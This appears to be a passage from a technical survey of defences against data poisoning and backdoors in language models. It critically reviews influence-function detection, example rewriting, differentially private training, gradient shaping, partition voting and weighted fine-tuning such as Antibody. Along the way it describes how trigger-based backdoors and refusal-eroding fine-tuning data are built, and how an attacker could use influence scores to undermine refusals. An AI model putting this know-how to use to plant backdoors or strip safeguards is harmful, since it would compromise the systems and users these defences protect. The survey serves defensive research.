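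A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered answer to trace back to the training data. Researchers have therefore measured the influence of training examples on other things: test inputs rewritten to reverse their meaning, the loss on clean documents, samples of toxic text, and patterns of activity inside the model. Only the method that uses rewritten test inputs was designed to find backdoors.

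### Reversing the meaning of test inputs

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) compares each training example's influence before and after rewriting the test inputs. A clean positive review teaches the model that praise means "positive". If the defender negates a test input, the same lesson should push the prediction the other way, so the review's influence should change sign. A poisoned review might instead teach the model that "James Bond" means "positive". The name is still in the input after the rewrite, so this review's influence should stay strong and keep its sign.

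Li tested the method on T5-small, a small language model from Google. The main detection test used 1,000 examples from SST-2, 33 of them (3.3%) poisoned. Li computed influence scores with EK-FAC and averaged them over a set of test inputs. The six rewrites included adding "Not:" at the start, replacing words with their opposites and turning the text into a negative question. One detection rule flags the examples whose influence varies most across the rewrites. Another, voting, flags those that look suspicious under several types of rewrite. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. The last column is calculated from the other two.

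| Detection rule | Precision | Recall | Examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | 3.5% | 100% | about 943 |
| Variance across six rewrites | 66% | 100% | 50 |
| Voting across types of rewrite | 100% | 91% | 30 |
| Variance and voting combined | 33% | 100% | 100 |

With one rewrite, the method is hardly better than flagging every example, which would give a precision of 3.3%. Voting finds 30 of the 33 poisoned examples and flags no clean ones.

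The comparison between one rewrite and six is doubtful, however. Li traces the 3.5% to a larger experiment on 50,000 examples, 1,000 of them poisoned. The method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned, so recall there would be about 2%, not 100%. On average, 653 examples chosen at random would include about 13 poisoned ones. It is unclear whether Li also ran the single rewrite on the smaller set.

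The variance rule doesn't follow from the original idea either. Li expects the influence of poisoned examples to stay the same when the meaning flips, but this rule flags the examples whose influence changes most. Li's explanation is that different rewrites interact differently with the trigger. The rule may work, but this explanation is weak because two of the six rewrites, paraphrasing and reordering clauses, preserve the meaning. A clean example's influence should therefore also vary, changing sign under some rewrites and not others.

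Li says the method needs no prior knowledge of the attack, but the larger experiment used the 100 test inputs with the most trigger words, which a defender could not have selected without that knowledge. The argument depends on the trigger being in the test input, because otherwise a poisoned review has no special way to affect the prediction. Li also tested whether detection thresholds set with two types of rewrite would work for a third, and measured an average precision of 79% and recall of 96%. Setting thresholds this way presumably requires examples already known to be poisoned.

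### Whether removing the flagged examples repaired the model

Li reports that removing the flagged examples returned the model to near-clean performance, but the larger attack had done little damage. Across 32 test tasks, the model trained on clean data gave positive answers 62.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the poisoned model. Accuracy was 56.52% for the clean model, the poisoned model and the model retrained after removal, and 56.53% before any fine-tuning.

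The attack had a clearer effect on a few tasks. Positive answers rose from 57.7% to 68.6% on one set of tweets and from 51.0% to 62.9% on Amazon reviews. But on SST-2, the clean and poisoned models both labeled all 500 test reviews positive, so the attack could not have raised the share of positive answers. Li does not report an attack success rate for inputs containing the trigger. The repair is also hard to match to the attack, because Li describes removing 50 examples from the 1,000-example set, while the larger attack used 1,000 poisoned examples.

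A second experiment used a more visible backdoor. Li poisoned 1% of GSM8K, a collection of about 7,500 school maths problems, by changing people's names to "James Bond" and the answers to "James Bond always wins." Li then trained DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the data. Six of the ten examples that the method ranked highest were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. After Li removed those 100 and retrained, the model no longer gave the attacker's answer, and its accuracy on ordinary problems was unchanged.

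This is the best evidence for the method, but it is surprising because about 60 of the 75 poisoned problems were still in the data. Perhaps the fifteen removed were the ones that mattered, or the backdoor was so fragile that another training run would have failed to produce it anyway. Removing 100 random problems would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Li reports no such control. A defender could also have found this poison without influence scores, by looking for answers that occur many times.

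Li's test on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, shows that scale is a problem. The computer had too little memory for the six-rewrite method, so Li used a simpler test, a threshold on the influence scores alone. With 5% of the data poisoned, the threshold caught every poisoned example (100% recall) but flagged about 85% of all examples, for a precision of 5.9%.

### Poison that acts without a trigger

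Poison that affects ordinary inputs is easier to defend against, because the damage is visible without a trigger. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) studies such attacks on summarisation models. The attacker pairs normal documents with summaries that reverse the sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or introduce a demographic stereotype. The model then writes similarly distorted summaries of new documents.

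The defence starts by fine-tuning the model on the suspect data. It then uses DataInf to estimate each training pair's influence on the loss over 1,000 clean documents, and selects the 20% of pairs with the largest scores, positive or negative. Filters check these candidates for the four expected attacks. For example, one compares the sentiment of the document with that of the summary. Finally, the defence trains the model to raise its loss on the flagged pairs (gradient ascent), to undo what it learned from them.

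Thota and Nilizadeh tested nine models on six datasets. With 10% of the data poisoned, the top 20% of pairs by influence contained between 71% and 86% of the poisoned pairs, depending on the model and attack, whereas a random 20% would have contained about 20% of them. More than half of the pairs in that top 20% were still clean, but filtering raised precision to between 86% and 96%.

The reported recall after filtering is between 84% and 94%, which is higher than the share of all poison that was among the candidates. That is impossible if recall counts all the poison, since the filters remove candidates and never add any. Recall may instead count only the poison that reached the filters. If so, the whole procedure would find about 80% of the poison in sentiment attacks on BART, a summarisation model, because 86% reached the filters and the reported recall is 93%. For demographic attacks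 on Vicuna-13B, the same calculation gives 60%.

It is also uncertain how much the influence scores help to find the poisoned pairs. The filters look for exactly the distortions that the attacker introduced, and no method in the main comparison applies the filters alone to all the data. If a sentiment filter found the same pairs by itself, the defender would not need influence scores.

Gradient ascent removed the unwanted behaviour in 85.3% of cases, compared with 100% for removing flagged examples and retraining from scratch. The 100% figure is odd, because the detector misses some poisoned examples. Gradient ascent took 14 minutes and retraining took 18, and both first need another 14 minutes to compute influence. Gradient ascent therefore cuts the total time from 32 minutes to 28, a much smaller saving than the four- to sixfold one that Thota and Nilizadeh claim. The saving could be larger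 for big models, for which they estimate that gradient ascent would take eight minutes and retraining several hours.

They also tested an attacker who spreads the poison evenly over high, medium and low influence, and recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. If these levels describe the defender's own ranking, only about a third of the poison should reach the top 20%, which again suggests that recall doesn't count the poison missed at the first stage.

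The method would be harder to use against backdoors, because a good backdoor hardly changes the loss on clean documents. The method also needs a set of clean documents. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that a defender who has none could use training examples with low influence instead, but the defender would first have to choose documents to measure that influence on.

### Penalising tokens instead of deleting documents

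Coalson and colleagues, whose method IF-GUIDE scores training data for toxicity, found that deleting high-scoring documents achieved little. They trained Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model, on a billion tokens of web text and measured each document's average influence on a set of toxic completions. Removing up to 10% of the documents, highest scores first, and retraining from scratch reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

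Coalson and colleagues blame part of this on the scores. Documents with high influence often contain many common words that have nothing to do with toxicity. They therefore subtract each document's influence on non-toxic completions from its influence on toxic ones:

$$\Delta I(z) = (\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z;\theta)$$

Here ḡ<sub>tox</sub> and ḡ<sub>safe</sub> are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of toxic and non-toxic completions. Since a document's loss is a sum over its tokens, the score splits into one score per token. IF-GUIDE selects high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, starting with documents that contain many of them, until it has selected 2% of all tokens. It then trains the model with the loss

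$$-\sum_{j \notin T} \log p_j \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p_j$$

where p<sub>j</sub> is the probability that the model gives to token j, T is the set of selected tokens, and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is 1 in the experiments. The first sum is ordinary training. The second teaches the model to make the selected tokens less likely.

The table compares this with a filter that removes toxic documents using the same classifier that later scores the model's output. Toxicity is the worst score among 25 completions of a prompt, averaged over many prompts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

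| Model | Toxicity, no defence | Toxicity, filter | Toxicity, IF-GUIDE | Perplexity, no defence | Perplexity, IF-GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.557 | 0.339 | 0.101 | 25.84 | 26.77 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.571 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 20.80 | 21.88 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.585 | 0.375 | 0.118 | 18.74 | 22.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.584 | 0.371 | 0.127 | 17.83 | 23.01 |

IF-GUIDE reduced toxicity by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5, but it raised perplexity by 29% for Llama-3.2-1B. When Coalson and colleagues used the method to train existing models further, toxicity fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9 and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. Scores computed with Pythia-160M often worked about as well for a larger model as that model's own scores, which makes the less compute-intensive scoring described earlier practical, at least for toxicity.

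The form of the penalty may explain some of the damage. Ordinary training pushes a token's score up with strength 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the push fades as the model learns to predict the token. The penalty pushes the score down with the same strength, so its push grows as the token becomes less likely, reaching 0.999 at a probability of 0.001. The loss also has no lower limit. Gradient ascent has the same property, and Thota and Nilizadeh limit its effect with a low learning rate, at most 50 steps and a check that stops training if summaries get worse.

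These results can't show how much of the improvement comes from the influence scores and how much from the penalty, because the filters in the comparison delete text while IF-GUIDE penalises it. Separating the two effects would require penalising tokens selected by an ordinary toxicity classifier.

Coalson and colleagues did not test triggers, and they needed 10,000 toxic reference examples to define the behaviour. Penalising flagged examples could work well against a backdoor with two labels, because making the false label less likely also makes the true one more likely. For the same reason, though, penalising a clean example that the defender flagged by mistake would teach the model the wrong answer, whereas deleting it would only waste some data.

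### Influence on a concept inside the model

A set of example answers may capture the wrong thing. If a defender traces a violent answer that also mentions identity checks and free speech, the highest-ranked training examples may be about law. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace a pattern of internal activity instead. For an input x, a layer of the model produces a list of numbers a(x), and researchers can often find a direction v in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, such as malice. The behaviour to trace is then

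$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$$

and the rest of the influence formula stays the same.

The experiments used data known to cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. Half of each of the four datasets was normal, and the other half contained extreme opinions, insecure code, harmful medical advice or wrong maths. Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on each mixture, removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had another model rate the answers for malice. Removing these examples substantially reduced malice with every dataset, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% of examples could make a model more malicious than training on the full mixture.

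Much faster methods did almost as well in some cases. The simplest, called Vector Filter, takes the dot product of v with the model's activity on a training example, and needs no gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian. But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the wrong maths, where the bad examples have little obvious connection to malice.

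Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training it on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest also raised instruction-following to 67, but raised malice to just 0.8.

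v is useful to a defender because it can describe a feared behaviour without naming a trigger. This should help most when the behaviour is rare in clean data. It should help less against the film-review attacks, where the unwanted behaviour is answering "positive", which is also the answer in about half of the clean examples. Half of each mixture in the experiments was harmful, a far larger share than in a typical poisoning attack.

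### What influence functions estimate

All of these methods assume that a score says something about training without the example. For neural networks, the practical formula estimates something else, which *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) calls the proximal Bregman response function. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the formula is exact for this function, so it should not be seen as a rough approximation of retraining. Let θˢ be the parameters of the trained model. The function gives the parameters that minimise

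$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(\hat y_i(\theta), \hat y_i(\theta^s)\big) + \varepsilon L(z;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

The middle term changes the weight of example z, and the last keeps the parameters near their present values. In the first term, ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the model's output on training example i, and D<sub>i</sub> is a measure of distance called a Bregman divergence:

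$$D_i(y, y^s) = L_i(y) - L_i(y^s) - \nabla L_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s)$$

With the usual loss for classifiers, the training label cancels out of this expression, leaving the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's current probabilities and its new ones.

The first term makes the formula less suited to finding backdoors. A defender wants to know how the model would behave if it had never seen the poison, but this term holds the model to its present answers on all the training data, including the attacker's answer on the 345 reviews that contain "cf". The score could still show that a poisoned review pushes the model towards the false answer, but not that the backdoor would disappear without the whole group.

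A separate group at Singapore Management University (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that they performed poorly in most settings. The group gives three reasons: approximations of the inverse Hessian are inaccurate for models this large, it is uncertain whether fine-tuning has converged, and a change in parameters need not produce a corresponding change in behaviour. Better computation could help with the first problem, but the third would remain even with an exact Hessian.

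Methods that follow the course of training do not assume that it has converged, but their estimates also have errors. To measure these errors, Deng and colleagues removed an example from one training update, continued training as before, and recorded how the loss on a test example changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these true effects and the estimated ones, which is 1 if both are in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation was between 0.16 and 0.33 when the estimates assumed plain gradient descent. Accounting for the AdamW optimiser raised it to between 0.28 and 0.67, depending on the learning rate. For the older and smaller GPT-2, it reached 0.84.

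The remaining error was larger when the learning rate was high and when many steps followed the update. Poison that appears early in a long training run should therefore be the hardest to score. The test also covers only one appearance of one example, so even a correlation of 1 would not mean that the scores predict the effect of removing a group of examples.

### Deleting examples compared with rewriting them

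If deleting influential examples changes little, the scores may point to the wrong examples, or deletion may be a weak way of using them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, separated these explanations by treating the same examples in different ways. They used EK-FAC to score fine-tuning data for its influence on abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They then deleted the 2.5% of examples with the highest or lowest scores, doubled their weight, or rewrote their answers as either refusals to guess or attempts to answer. They retrained from the same starting point each time, with the data in the same order, and used random examples for comparison.

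In four models with one to seven billion parameters, deleting examples or giving them extra weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting examples had much larger effects in the intended direction, and rewriting influential ones did more than rewriting random ones. The scores had therefore identified useful examples, even though deleting them had little effect.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo2-7B. The table shows scores on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. A higher score means safer behaviour. Without any change, the model scored 0.841.

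| Treatment | Highest influence on refusal | Lowest influence on refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the examples predicted to help made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of those predicted to harm made it slightly safer. Only the rewrites that discouraged refusal changed this score much. On another collection of harmful requests, rewriting the highest-ranked examples to encourage refusal raised the score from 0.792 to 0.880. But the model then refused many harmless requests too, and its score on a test for this fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

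The toy classifier from earlier shows why rewriting a poisoned example might do more than deleting it. Once 345 identical poisoned reviews have raised the probability of "positive" to 98.0%, each review pushes the score for "positive" up with a strength of only 0.02. Deleting a review removes that push, while correcting its label replaces it with a push of 0.98 in the other direction, so the change is about fifty times as large.

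The difference matters when a detector misses some of the poison. Suppose it finds 314 of the 345 reviews, or 91%, the same recall as Li's voting rule. If the defender deletes those 314, the other 31 still raise the probability of "positive" to 85%. If the defender corrects their labels instead, the probability falls to 9%, because the model now trains on 314 reviews that pair "cf" with "negative". To lower the probability to 50%, the defender would have to delete 339 reviews but correct only 170.

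Real poisoned examples are not identical, and a real model could find other ways to fit them. Correction also requires knowing the right answer. If there are only two labels, the defender can switch them, but someone has to write a new answer for a poisoned conversation. Luo and colleagues wrote their new answers from templates for refusing or complying, and they did not test data that contained a backdoor. Their results also show that an attacker could use influence scores, since changing the answers to 2.5% of well-chosen examples roughly halved the model's score on HarmBench.

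### Whether a correct ranking is enough

Defenders can reasonably reply that they need only a ranking with the poison near the top, not accurate influence scores. Low rank correlations do not refute this argument. Suppose two methods rank 1,000 examples, and both put the same 33 poisoned ones first, but each orders the other 967 at random. Both would be perfect detectors, yet the correlation between their rankings would be only about 0.1, because it depends almost entirely on the order of the clean examples.

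Schoenegger and Roth (2026) make a related argument in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, which compares 12 methods across seven models and five tasks. Methods that use different information, such as gradients and shared words, mostly disagreed. Some gradient-based methods also had almost no rank correlation with each other, but one method's scores could predict which of two documents another would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that a low correlation over the full dataset does not rule out using one method in place of another.

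However, their test of prediction is too lenient for a defender to rely on. It fits a separate rule for each test input, and the rule may use the scores in either direction. A method that ranked every document in exactly the reverse order would pass perfectly, but a defender who removed its top-ranked documents would keep the poisoned ones. High accuracy on this test together with an average correlation near zero suggests that the order is correct for some test inputs and reversed for others.

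Removing examples and retraining tests a ranking more directly, and the results so far are mixed. It worked for Kowal and colleagues, whose harmful examples were numerous and unlike the rest of the data, but worked poorly for Coalson and colleagues, perhaps because toxic language appears in small amounts across many web pages. A poisoned dataset could resemble either case, depending on how much the attacker's examples have in common.

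## Limiting the influence of every training example

A defender who cannot tell which examples are poisoned could limit how much any example can change the model, so that a few poisoned ones have little effect, whatever the trigger. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) argues for this approach because filters usually depend on assumptions about the attack. For example, an early filter called RONI assumed that poison lowers a model's accuracy, so it missed attacks that targeted only a few inputs.

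The limit also applies to clean examples, so a defender has to make it tight enough to stop the poison but loose enough for the model to learn its task.

### Clipping and noise

The best-known method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which researchers developed to stop models from revealing private training data. It starts by computing the gradient g<sub>i</sub> of each example in a batch separately. It then shortens (clips) any gradient longer than a chosen length C, without changing its direction:

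$$\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right)$$

Finally, it adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and takes a step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{|B|}\Big(\sum_{i \in B} \bar g_i + \sigma C\,\xi\Big)$$

Here ξ is a list of random numbers, one per parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise multiplier σ sets the amount of noise. Clipping limits how much each example can change the model, and the noise hides much of the remaining influence.

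The toy classifier that adds up one weight per word shows the effect. Suppose every review has 20 different words, each batch has 100 reviews, and C and σ are both 1. A clipped gradient of length 1, spread evenly over 20 weights, changes each by 1/√20, or 0.22 units. One pass through 6,900 reviews takes 69 steps, and the noise added to the weight of "cf" totals about √69, or 8.3 units. A single poisoned review contributes only 0.22 units, far less than the noise. But 345 poisoned reviews contribute up to 77 units, about nine times the noise, so the model can still learn the backdoor. The weight of a legitimate word that occurs in only 20 reviews changes by at most 4.5 units, which is less than the noise, so the word is hard to learn.

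### The guarantee against several poisoned examples

Differential privacy is a limit on how much one example can change the probability of any outcome of training. Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one example, and S any set of possible models, such as those with a certain backdoor. In its pure form, the definition requires

$$\Pr[M(D') \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D) \in S]$$

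A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) extends this to an attacker who changes k examples. Each change multiplies the limit by e<sup>ε</sup>, so the attacker can raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e<sup>kε</sup>. To raise it by a factor of τ, the attacker must change at least (ln τ)/ε examples.

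The table applies this to 250 poisoned examples, about as many as researchers have needed to plant a backdoor during pretraining. The last two columns show the highest attack success rate possible under the guarantee if the rate after training on clean data would be 8.3% (as for rare words on SST-2) or 0.01%.

| ε | Factor for 250 examples | Limit if the clean rate is 8.3% | Limit if the clean rate is 0.01% |
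|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10<sup>108</sup> | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 12 | 92.5% | 0.12% |
| 0.001 | 1.3 | 10.7% | 0.013% |

With ε = 1, the factor is e<sup>250</sup>, which guarantees nothing. With ε = 0.01, it is about 12, which is useful only if the outcome would otherwise be rare. Multiplying the 8.3% error rate by 12 gives about 100%. Applying the same factor to the correct answers shows that their share can fall from 91.7% to no lower than 7.5%, which limits the error rate to 92.5%. A classifier with two labels makes too many ordinary mistakes for this guarantee to help much. It would be more useful for a model that generates text, where the attacker's chosen output may be very unlikely without the poison.

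DP-SGD satisfies a weaker form of the definition, which adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side. The results of Ma and colleagues then give

$$P_k \le e^{k\varepsilon} P_0 + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

where P<sub>0</sub> is the probability of the outcome without poison and P<sub>k</sub> its probability with k poisoned examples. The added term also grows exponentially with k, so enough poison could make even an otherwise impossible outcome certain.

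These limits describe the worst case, and real attacks may do less. Ma and colleagues attacked small linear models trained with other private methods, which add noise to the loss or to the finished parameters. Their attacks grew stronger as they altered more examples, but never reached the theoretical limit. On a dataset of 1,598 wines, with ε = 1, altering 100 of them substantially raised the predicted quality of a bad wine. For 100 altered examples, the guarantee allows a factor of e<sup>100</sup>, which is too large to be a useful limit. Private training may protect better than the formula implies, or better attacks may exist.

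### Gradient shaping

Hong and colleagues used DP-SGD without requiring a meaningful privacy guarantee, and chose C and σ only for their effect on poison. They call this gradient shaping. It relies on their observation that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be larger than those of clean examples and to point in different directions.

They tested it on images and shopping records. In the targeted attacks, the attacker tries to make a model misclassify one particular test input by adding correctly labeled examples that the model represents in almost the same way as that input. The table shows results for attacks made while an already trained model was trained further. The last column shows the share of its original accuracy that the model lost because of the defence.

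| Data | Poisoned examples | Defence | Success, ordinary training | Success, defended | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | One | Clipping | 46.6% | 9.3% | Under 10% |
| Small photographs | One | Clipping | 50.0% | 21.0% | 48% |
| Small photographs | One | Clipping and noise | 50.0% | 21.2% | 15% |
| Shopping records | Several | Clipping | 100% | At least 94.7% | 1% |
| Shopping records | Several | Clipping and noise | 100% | 7.1% | 75% |

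Clipping worked fairly well against a single poisoned example, but an attacker could overcome it by adding more. On the shopping records, the strictest clipping raised the average number of poisoned examples needed for a successful attack from 1.1 to 5.4. Noise raised it to 27.5, but by then the model had lost three-quarters of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues explain that the noise stays the same size throughout training, while the gradients shrink as the model learns. They suggest adjusting the noise to the average gradient, which would give up the privacy guarantee.

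Clipping also had mixed results against attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. When the training data contained 40 mislabelled images for every 100 clean ones, clipping reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Against a stronger attack, which added thousands of copies of the same few images, strict clipping increased this loss from 17.8% to 21.7%.

Hong and colleagues measured a backdoor's gradients but did not test gradient shaping against a backdoor. They added a white square to 1% of a set of clothing images and labeled those images "coat". Early in further training, the poisoned images had much larger gradients than the clean ones, but the difference faded as the model learned to associate the square with the label. Clipping would therefore have most of its effect before the model has learned the backdoor. If there are enough poisoned examples for the model to learn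 the backdoor anyway, clipping does little to undo it.

### The cost for language models

Google's VaultGemma, released in 2025, shows what private training requires when a developer uses it for all of pretraining. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues trained this one-billion-parameter model on the same 13-trillion-token mixture as Google's earlier Gemma 2 (*VaultGemma*, 2025). The noise does less harm in a large batch, because the gradients add up while the amount of noise stays the same. They therefore used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch, or 530 million tokens per update, and trained on 2,048 of Google's chips.

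VaultGemma correctly answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without privacy, answered 39.8%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019 answered 6.0%. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, VaultGemma scored 39.1%, below Gemma 3 (61.0%) and GPT-2 (47.9%). Sinha and colleagues judge that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier.

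Even so, the guarantee is far too weak to rule out a backdoor from 250 documents. VaultGemma has ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup> for each sequence. By the formula above, 13 poisoned sequences are enough to raise the limit on an outcome's probability to 100%, even if the outcome would never occur without them. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture repeated some documents up to seven times, with each copy counting separately. An attacker might therefore need only two documents to raise the limit to 100%, though two documents wouldn't necessarily be enough to plant a backdoor.

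Private training also makes it harder to learn rare facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles that included 124 about artificial intelligence. They asked the model to write articles on the same AI topics. An automatic check found that 32.9% of its claims were correct before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private fine-tuning with ε = 16, and 31.6% with ε = 8. Human checkers also found fewer correct claims with private training.

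Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to occur several times before a privately trained model learned it. With stricter privacy, the model did not learn even the most frequent facts they tested. DP-SGD cannot distinguish a repeated fact from a repeated trigger, so the privacy settings that most easily block a single poisoned example also block a fact that occurs once. If an attacker can add hundreds of examples, the model is more likely to learn the trigger than any legitimate fact that occurs in only a few documents.

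### Training on separate parts and voting

Levine and Feizi (2021) proposed a guarantee that weakens much more slowly as the amount of poison increases. The defender divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and gives the answer that most models choose. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based on its own content, so adding one example doesn't move any others. Each added example can therefore affect only one model and change at most one vote. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists this method among training-time defences.

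Suppose 1,000 models classify a text, with 700 votes for one label, 250 for another and 50 for the rest. Each poisoned example could move one vote from the first label to the second, reducing the lead of 450 by two. After 225 such changes, both labels would have 475 votes. Changing the answer therefore takes at least 225 poisoned examples, or 226 if the defender breaks ties in favor of the first label. This bound holds for any trigger, and the defender can calculate it for each input from the votes alone.

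If the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, the protection halves, because one alteration can remove a clean example from one part of the data and add a poisoned one to another. The 345 altered reviews in the SST-2 experiments could therefore affect up to 690 models.

The number of parts limits the guarantee. Even if all the models agree, the guarantee covers only about half as many added examples as there are models. Withstanding 250 added examples would require more than 500 models, and if 6,900 reviews were split among them, each would learn from fewer than 14. A web-scale dataset is large enough for this, but each of 1,000 models would still learn from only a thousandth of it, and all 1,000 would have to run to produce an answer. Ten models would take less compute, but could withstand at most four or five poisoned examples.

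Voting also suits classification better than generating text. Two models can give the same advice in different words, so a vote on whole answers might have no clear winner. The models could vote on each token instead, but the guarantee for the whole text would then be no stronger than the guarantee for the closest vote. Starting every model from the same pretrained one would make it possible to train each on a small part of the data, but any poison in the pretraining data would affect all of them, so the guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning data.

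### Giving less weight to poorly fitted examples

Other methods reduce the influence of some examples more than others. Tilted empirical risk minimization (TERM), from 2020, replaces the average loss with

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{t L_i}\Big)$$

where L<sub>i</sub> is the loss on example i. In the gradient, each example's weight is proportional to e<sup>tL<sub>i</sub></sup>, so a negative t gives less weight to examples with a high loss. With t = −1, the weight is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the training label. A mislabelled review to which the model gives a probability of 0.001 counts about a thousandth as much as one that it fits well.

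This works only while the model fits the poisoned examples poorly. Once it has learned that "cf" means "positive", the poisoned reviews have a low loss and count as much as clean ones. DPoE instead gives less weight to examples that a small model fits easily.

Graf and colleagues included TERM in their comparison, with these attack success rates:

| Trigger | SST-2 | OffensEval | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
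| Rare word | 17.3% | 7.8% | 84.5% |
| Fixed sentence | 98.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Grammatical | 92.8% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Style | 79.9% | 74.9% | 57.6% |

TERM stopped most rare-word attacks on two of the tasks but almost none of the fixed-sentence attacks. The difference may be due to how fast the model learns each trigger. At the start of training, a classifier gives all labels similar probabilities for every review, so all examples have similar weights and it can begin to learn the trigger. In the toy classifier, a five-word sentence raises five word weights at once, so the model would learn it about five times as fast as a single word, perhaps before TERM has reduced the weight of the poisoned examples.

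### Antibody

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) weights training examples to protect companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. A customer's dataset may pair harmful requests with compliant answers, and training on these pairs can make a model stop refusing such requests. The company controls the training and can prepare the model beforehand.

Antibody's first stage takes place before the customer's data arrives. The company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, while also reducing how much a small change in its parameters could make harmful answers more likely. If L<sub>harm</sub> is the loss on a set of harmful answers, the added penalty is

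$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert \phi - \theta \rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi) \;\approx\; \rho\,\lVert \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) \rVert$$

where ρ is the size of the change. Minimising this makes the gradients of harmful examples small, so that later training on similar examples moves the model less. Another term simulates one step of harmful training and teaches the model to keep refusing after it.

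In the second stage, the company fine-tunes the model on the customer's data. For each request x with answer y, Antibody compares the probability of that answer with the probability of a stock refusal y<sub>r</sub>, such as "I cannot fulfill your request". It turns the results into weights that sum to one over the batch:

$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

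Here π is the model's probability, and the temperature τ is 1 in the experiments. If a batch contains 13 ordinary examples with a score r of 2 and 3 harmful ones with a score of −2, the harmful examples make up 19% of the batch but get 0.4% of the weight. Antibody recalculates the weights at every step.

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 20% of the data in the standard setting. They measured how often the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 699 malicious requests. The table compares Antibody with ordinary training and two earlier defences, Booster and Lisa. Booster prepares the model before fine-tuning, and Lisa alternates between the customer's data and examples of safe behaviour. For AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, "accuracy" is how often a judge model rated the fine-tuned model's answer above a reference answer.

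| Task | Harmful answers, ordinary | Booster | Lisa | Antibody | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 36.3% | 14.3% | 22.9% | 1.5% | 92.7% | 93.6% |
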